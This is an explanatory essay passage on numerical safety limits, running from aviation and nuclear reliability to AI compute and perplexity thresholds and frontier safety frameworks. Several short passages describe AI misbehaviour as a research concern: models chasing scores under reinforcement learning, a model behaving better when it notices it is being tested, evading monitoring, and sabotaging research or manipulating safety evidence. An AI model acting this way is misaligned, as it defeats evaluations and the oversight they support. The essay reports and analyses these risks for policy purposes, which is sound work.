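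The NRC uses the goals to judge its regulations, not as a pass mark for individual plants. By 1990, a sample of risk studies suggested that plants were already well within the health limits. Core damage frequency matters more when the NRC considers requiring a safety improvement at existing plants. Unless the improvement is needed for adequate protection, the agency must show that it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Its 1995 guidelines treat a reduction in core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 or more as clearly substantial. A plant already below 1 in 10,000 cannot achieve a reduction that large, so smaller improvements need closer judgment, which can limit what the NRC requires.

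### Rates too low to test

The main objection to such limits is that nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets them. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait for just one failure:

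| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than 10 copies of such expensive systems, and one failure would give only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a perfect test would prove. If a system has run for T hours without failing, and engineers have no other information about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

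T ÷ (T + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running a billion more, it must already have run a billion without failure. Engineers can claim better odds only if they had good reasons to trust the system before the test.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rare. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A good record with earlier products helps, but not enough. If a development method has succeeded 10 times out of 10, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance of failure next time is still 1 in 12,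 far above one in a billion.

Nuclear plants have a milder version of the same problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a country would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years of running 100 reactors.

Compliance therefore depends on models. Engineers estimate how often each part fails, work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a control system and its backup each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if 1 in 1,000 failures of the main system also disables the backup, the chance is about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. The result depends almost entirely on how often one failure causes the other, which is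 very hard to measure.

The assumption that failures are independent is harder to defend for software. Teams that write separate versions of a program tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so two versions fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the one-in-a-billion requirement for aircraft excluded software faults. Certification relied instead on whether developers had followed strict procedures. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reported that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that the doubt was now about whether engineers could trust the simulator and the program that checked the answers.

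A small chance that the whole analysis is wrong can outweigh everything it contains. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but that 10 percent are much worse, at 1 in 100. A passenger who does not know which kind of model they are boarding faces a risk of

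0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000.

Even if only 1 model in 100 were that bad, the risk would be about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the certified figure. In this invented example, lowering the certified figure would barely change the risk. Reducing the share of bad models would change it more, as would watching a new model closely while it builds up a safe record.

### The assumption about pilots on the 737 MAX

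Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation and counteract it within seconds, so it classified the failure in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic.

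That classification made the limit 10,000 times looser. It also meant the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, so MCAS could act on data from one sensor. On the two flights, the crews faced several warnings at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The risk of a crash can depend heavily on the pilots, as an invented example shows. If a sensor fault activates the software once in 100,000 flight hours, the risk stays within 1 in a billion per hour only if pilots fail to recover in no more than 1 case in 10,000. If they fail in 1 case in 10, the risk is 1 in a million per hour, as high as the rate for all severe accidents in the Concorde calculation. Better calculations for the other parts would not reveal this higher risk.

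Congress responded with a 2020 law on aircraft certification, and the FAA revised its guidance in 2024 to emphasise clearly documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers may still count on the crew to deal with a failure if the response takes no exceptional skill or strength and the assumption fits service experience and tests of human performance. The one-in-a-billion limit did not change, which was reasonable because a stricter limit for catastrophic failures would not have applied to a failure that Boeing had put in another category.

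Nuclear risk studies have a similar weakness. In 1987 the Advisory Committee noted that the available methods mainly assessed a plant's design, and asked for a separate objective for how well people operated the plant. The Commission agreed that operation was vital to safety but said it could not be quantified like the other objectives.

### What the calculations are good for

Defenders of numerical limits can point out that a written calculation gives other people something to check. An investigator can find the assumption about pilots in Boeing's assessment and ask what evidence supported it. Because the large release limit and the health limits were both numbers, NRC staff could compare them and discover that they did not match. If regulators had asked only for "reasonable" safety, such mistakes would have been harder to find. But writing down assumptions helps only if somebody independent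 examines them before an accident, and the 737 MAX entered service with the assumption about pilots unchanged.

The other defence is the safety record. Airline accident rates have fallen a long way since the 1960s, and the FAA says it kept the Concorde figures because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. This record is good evidence for the whole system of certification, which includes backup systems, the rule against single failures, pilot training and accident investigation. It is much weaker evidence for the number itself, because a limit of 1 in 100 million or 1 in 10 billion, combined with the same engineering rules, might have produced a similar record.

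Some engineers would stop assigning probabilities to design faults, because they think such probabilities are impossible to establish and encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, arguing that a calculation showing only limited grounds for confidence in a new system is still useful, since the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. That is a good reason to calculate, as long as regulators treat the result as an estimate that could be wrong.

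The method also needs information that took decades to collect. The Concorde calculation began with an accident rate from millions of hours of flying. Engineers knew many of the ways an aircraft could fail and had measured how often its parts failed. Nuclear regulators had few severe accidents to learn from, but they could list the pumps, valves and pipes whose failure might damage a core. Both groups also had a baseline for comparison, though a debatable one, such as existing air travel, coal power or the ordinary risk of dying in an accident. A new technology may have none of these, which is a problem for proposals to cap the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

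Littlewood and Strigini saw two honest options when nobody can demonstrate a system's safety in advance. Regulators can refuse to allow the system, or they can set a less strict requirement for its first years and openly defend it as a political decision about how much risk to accept.

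## Training compute and perplexity as triggers for AI rules

Lawmakers who wanted rules for the most capable AI models had no accident record like aviation's to start from. They also needed a way to pick out those models before anyone had tested them, because one of the duties they had in mind was testing for dangerous abilities.

Most rule-makers chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers have to book chips for a large training run well in advance, so they know roughly how much compute the run will take before it starts. An outsider with access to the records can check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

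### Estimating a model's compute

For language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Two models that Meta released in 2024 show how the formula works:

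| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

The larger model is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American one of 10²⁶. To reach 10²⁶ with 15 trillion tokens, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

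### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order gave no reason for either number, and both were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the main threshold, so that threshold would apply only to the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

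EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ floating-point operations two months after Biden's order. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

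The United States and the European Union both set their training compute thresholds by comparison with existing models. The US chose 10²⁶ operations, just above those models, and the EU chose 10²⁵, just below the largest. The tenfold gap mostly reflects a choice about whether to include the largest existing models. Neither government published an estimate of how much more dangerous a model becomes between the two thresholds.

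The European threshold is only a trigger. A developer can argue that its model does not pose the risks in question, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament, but it kept 10²⁵ in its July 2025 guidelines.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, returned to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had used the same number. Under SB 53, the heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This revenue test reasonably aims to spare small companies the expense, but it does not measure danger. From 2027, a state department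 must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect in January 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

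### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 also uses numbers to define a catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve particular dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

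The figures have changed from bill to bill. SB 1047 used mass casualties, without a number, or $500 million in damage. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 includes no explanation for its figures, but its casualty and damage thresholds are at least of similar size. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so 50 deaths would be equivalent to about $650 million and 100 deaths to about $1.3 billion.

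Nuclear regulators limited the probability of a harm. SB 53 describes the harm but sets no numerical limit on its probability, so "foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. The harm figures are also unconnected to the compute threshold. If the law's duties cost a model's developer $2 million a year and can prevent a $1 billion disaster, they are worthwhile when they lower the yearly probability of that disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Deriving the 10²⁶ threshold from that figure would require an estimate of how the probability rises with compute, and none of these laws came with one.

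### Compute as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, called these rules shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data, later fine-tuning and access to tools can make a small model outperform a much larger one. If governments used compute at all, she wanted them to update the thresholds as the field changes and to use other measures of risk as well.

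Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agreed that compute is a crude proxy, but in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) they defended it as a first filter. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, it is easy to measure early, and a developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules normally gets a weaker model. They wanted regulators to use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and to base decisions about safeguards on that examination rather than on compute alone.

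On this account, false positives do little harm, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to go through some checks. False negatives are more serious, because nobody is obliged to examine a dangerous model below the threshold. Two developments since 2024 have made false negatives more likely.

Developers now use much more compute when a model runs. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer after 500,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁷. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

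The other development is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model in the table writes a trillion tokens, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10²³ operations and training on it about 5 × 10²². The EU counts the compute spent on generating training data, but the total is still less than a tenth of its threshold. That total excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the large model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its larger model's answers beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several reasoning tests.

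New York's legislators anticipated this. Their 2025 bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That is a sensible fix, but as distillation gets cheaper, capable models could fall below a dollar threshold just as they can fall below a compute threshold.

Hooker was right that a fixed threshold would go out of date, and Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a filter still holds where compute and ability rise together. Their claim about avoiding thresholds has held up least well, because a developer can now stay below one and give up much less ability than it would have in 2023.

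### Strong models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included some models that advanced the state of the art, and some took far fewer operations. McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

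The word "most" allows for the strongest models having used more. In the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, though it would still need enormous compute to run experiments and produce training data.

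This happens because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as the research group Epoch AI notes. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ from October 2023 would have to drop to about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later to catch the same ability. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and more companies can afford a large training run. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more developers over time while missing more of the abilities that worried lawmakers.

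This makes it hard to agree on a correction. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish conceded that this might cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports an objection from Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of what leading models use. He fears that compliance costs would favor the best-funded laboratories. In October he warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

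Sacks puts leading models near 10²⁷, and McCandlish puts most recent Claude models below 10²⁶. Both could be right about different companies, but outsiders can't easily check because developers usually keep their training compute secret. For the same reason, nobody has a reliable count of the models above each threshold. Public estimates put more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, compared with one or two when the EU chose that number, and far fewer above 10²⁶.

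The disclosure also matters for proposals to limit AI development by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the compute used in training runs and verify the caps by tracking chips. Participants in the backslashN discussion concluded that a secret project is easier to hide if a strong model needs fewer chips than people thought. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities turn out to need.

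### What perplexity measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by a different metric, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

Suppose a model reads the start of a line of code and gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the same as if each token had been given a probability of 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

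Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good answers and successful actions.

OpenAI uses a private collection of its own source code as the test text. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) adds that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Between those two points, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

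Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient method, a gain that a compute threshold doesn't capture. It also reaches its limit more slowly than scores on ordinary tests do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki argued that it could give warning of abilities that nobody had thought to test.

He proposes that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits that would evolve over time and suggested perplexity as a measure. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside body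 to verify compliance.

Neither that report nor 机器之心's account gives a number for the first limit. The closest thing to a justification for any number is the record of what earlier models could do at each loss, and that record is hard to extend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. A limit at 0.70 could therefore come too late for one dangerous ability and far too early for another.

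### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic scores models on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

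| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss while their index rose from 130 to 140.5. The blogger thezvi noticed a similar pattern in OpenAI's figures, where loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's version, which allows for other measurements, but that version would have to rely heavily on them.

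Kaplan's next objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up very little. They could change how they end pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, and still get a strong model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its capability index, though, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. That argument works best for models on sale. A developer could test an unreleased model at weak settings, and the index depends on settings. Anthropic used its best internal setup for Claude but the public versions of OpenAI's models.

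Kaplan also worries that if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers could take a smaller model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach it to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence, he cites results from an automated test of misaligned behaviour, on which lower is better. Anthropic's four latest models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest to the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, and the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the test.

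OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The choice between the two companies' metrics depends heavily on which danger is greater, and neither company has shown which is.

### Comparing one company's score with another's

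Losses reported by different companies can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is much easier to predict. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test, while OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's test in November 2026. Claude 1 had the lower loss but was not the better model.

Perplexity also depends on how a model splits up text. In the example above, three tokens together had a probability of 1/64. A model that splits the same text into six tokens, and gives each a probability of 1/2, also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64, but its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Measuring per character would solve this problem. Choosing the test text is harder, because developers could train on a public text, which would spoil it, and only the owner of a private text can check the result. An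 independent body could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it, but the companies would have to give it access to unreleased models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Kaplan would have these evaluators test unreleased models directly. He would keep loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A broad set of measures is harder to game than one number, but it makes it easier to dispute whether a company has reached the limit, especially if the measures conflict as often as they do in the table.

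### Waiting 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a time-based limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people could test the model before it starts to speed up the research. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

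A waiting period is easy to understand and doesn't require people to agree on what a given loss means. Its length could be based on how long testing and fixes take. If thorough tests take 40 days and fixing a typical problem takes another 30, a developer needs about 70 days. Amodei's range of 14 to 90 days is plausible on that basis, but both ends can't be right for the same tests.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026. A 90-day wait on the August model would have ended around when the November model was ready. But Amodei's proposal would make only a "much stronger" model wait, so the rule still needs a metric and a cut-off. On Anthropic's index, the November model is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, while Fable 5.1 was 4.7 points above Fable 5. Both the November model and Fable 5.1 would have to wait under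 a 4-point cut-off, but neither would under a 7-point one.

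## How AI developers define dangerous capability thresholds

Compute and perplexity give only indirect evidence of what a model can do. The leading AI developers have also adopted thresholds that refer directly to dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. The laws in California, New York and the European Union largely let companies choose their own capability thresholds.

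### If a model can do X

The policies consist mainly of promises that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place. A developer begins with a threat model, which is an account of how someone could use AI to cause a disaster. It then asks which abilities an AI model would need to make that disaster possible. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its "critical capability levels" as the minimal set of abilities a model must have for a given route to severe harm.

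Google tests new models against these thresholds. Because a model can improve between full assessments, the company also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. A model that crosses a threshold needs protection against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could run a stolen copy without any filters.

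OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An advisory group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

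The companies have very large disasters in mind. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Both levels of harm are far above the minimum of about 50 casualties in California's SB 53.

### The wording at three companies

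The table paraphrases the thresholds for three dangers. Anthropic's are from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, and OpenAI's are from version 2 of its framework. Google's are from version 3.0, published in September 2025. Google added lower warning levels to that version in April 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. A higher level covers models that can replace scarce world-class experts in developing new weapons. | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering process without people. | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.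 |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. |
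| Automated AI research | Can replace all research staff at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace because of automation. | High: worth a capable mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do the work of any AI research team at Google at roughly comparable cost. |

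Anthropic's biology thresholds have the same structure as OpenAI's, with one level for novices and another for new weapons. OpenAI has the most detailed cyberattack thresholds of the three developers, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

Much of the wording in these thresholds requires judgment to apply. OpenAI's High level for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers can measure assistance by giving a model to one group of novices, giving only older tools to another, and comparing how many complete a task. Suppose 10 percent succeed without the model and 15 percent with it. The framework gives no way to tell whether the extra 5 percentage points are "meaningful". The hiring guidelines of 1978 likewise mention practical significance without giving a figure.

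The choice of baseline is clearer, and it matters a great deal. If each of four successive models raises a novice's chance of success by half compared with the model before it, no single increase looks dramatic, but the chance is about five times what it was with the original tools (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Measuring against OpenAI's 2021 baseline would reveal this, as would the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low. If several developers reason this way, each could add a little risk until the total exceeds what any of them would have accepted in a single step.

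Google's phrase "additional expected harm" is closest to the cost rule, but calculating that harm would require a probability and the size of a loss, and the thresholds include neither. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Automated research has the most numerical thresholds. Developers worry that a model able to do AI research could help build a better model, which would do the research even faster, and that new dangers would appear before anyone was ready for them. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed in either of two cases.

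In the first case, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which the policy defines as within a factor of 5. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, the threshold would be met once models could do all their work for $5 billion a year. The policy gives no reason for choosing 5, but one possible reason is to provide early warning. If the cost of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that costs five times as much as the staff will cost the same as them in about a year and a half. Google's comparable threshold requires roughly equal cost, so on the same assumption it would be crossed about a year and a half later.

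In the second case, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. The policy's example begins with a year in which developers use 3 times as much compute and their methods become 3 times as efficient, which together are worth 9 times as much compute. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. In general, if the normal yearly gain is g and progress is k times as fast, the new yearly gain is g to the power k:

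| Pace of progress | Gain in one year | Time to make a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9× | 12 months |
| 1.5 times normal | 27× | 8 months |
| 2 times normal (Anthropic's threshold) | 81× | 6 months |
| 3 times normal | 729× | 4 months |
| 5 times normal (OpenAI's Critical level) | 59,049× | 2.4 months |

Automated research might improve methods without giving a company any more chips. If compute still grew threefold in a year, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That would fit three years of normal progress in methods into one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). The policy similarly warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

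The last row of the table uses OpenAI's definition, which is met when developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Two companies concerned about the same danger have therefore set their thresholds at twofold and fivefold speedups. Neither has published a calculation showing that the danger begins at its threshold, such as an estimate of how fast progress can be before safety testing falls behind. Both numbers are conventions, although a rough threshold may be good enough for noticing an explosive change.

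The baseline is as uncertain as the multiplier. When Anthropic introduced a research threshold in October 2024, it estimated average progress from 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant a gain of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. The 9-fold baseline in the current policy is only an illustration, but if normal progress were 35-fold, an 81-fold year would be only 24 percent faster than usual.

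Anthropic has changed the threshold repeatedly. In the 2024 version of the policy, a model could also cross it by doing all the work of an entry-level researcher. In March 2025 the company made this a separate, lower level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It was unclear whether this meant faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April the company clarified that it meant faster progress (Anthropic, 2026).

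In the July 2026 version, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown in progress. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its usual rate, AI tools that restored the usual rate would double the pace compared with a world without AI, but overall progress might only continue at a steady rate. The current test therefore compares progress with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

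That decision makes sense if the only danger is runaway acceleration. It fits less well with the company's concern that AI systems doing most of the research could also sabotage it or manipulate the evidence about their own safety, even if progress were steady. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but that threshold has no number and requires only that sabotage be "plausible".

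### Starting from a tolerable risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold states the highest probability of a given harm that people will accept, as aircraft and nuclear limits do. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies set risk thresholds first and use them to help set capability thresholds. For now, companies would still base most decisions on capability thresholds, because model abilities are easier to assess than probabilities of disaster. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is tolerable.

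An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that 20 groups a year make a serious attempt at a mass-casualty biological attack, and that each has a 0.01 percent chance of success without AI. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then about 0.2 percent. If a government will tolerate an extra 0.1 percentage points because of a new model, each group's chance may rise by 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 points, to 0.015 percent. The capability threshold is therefore an uplift of 1.5, meaning that the model makes success 1.5 times as likely. Changing the assumptions moves it a long way:

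| Serious attempts a year | Share of groups that safeguards deny the model's help | Highest tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 1.5× |
| 20 | 90 percent | 6× |
| 2 | None | 6× |
| 2 | 90 percent | 51× |

On these assumptions, the 5× figure Anthropic used when testing Claude Opus 4 would be far too lenient in the first row and stricter than necessary in the others. Nobody knows the number of serious attempts to within a factor of ten, or how well safeguards would stop a determined group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has objected to risk thresholds because estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to support them.

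The objection is a good reason not to approve a model solely because its calculated probability is below the limit, but a weaker reason to leave the tolerable risk unstated. Companies already have to estimate these quantities, at least implicitly, when they call a risk acceptable, and writing the estimates down would let other people challenge them. Rough figures can also exclude some answers. For example, all four rows of the table rule out an uplift of 100×. But the derived threshold could be anywhere between 1.5 and 51 depending on the assumptions, so whoever picks them makes most of the decision.

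At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or to say which capabilities would make them pause development.

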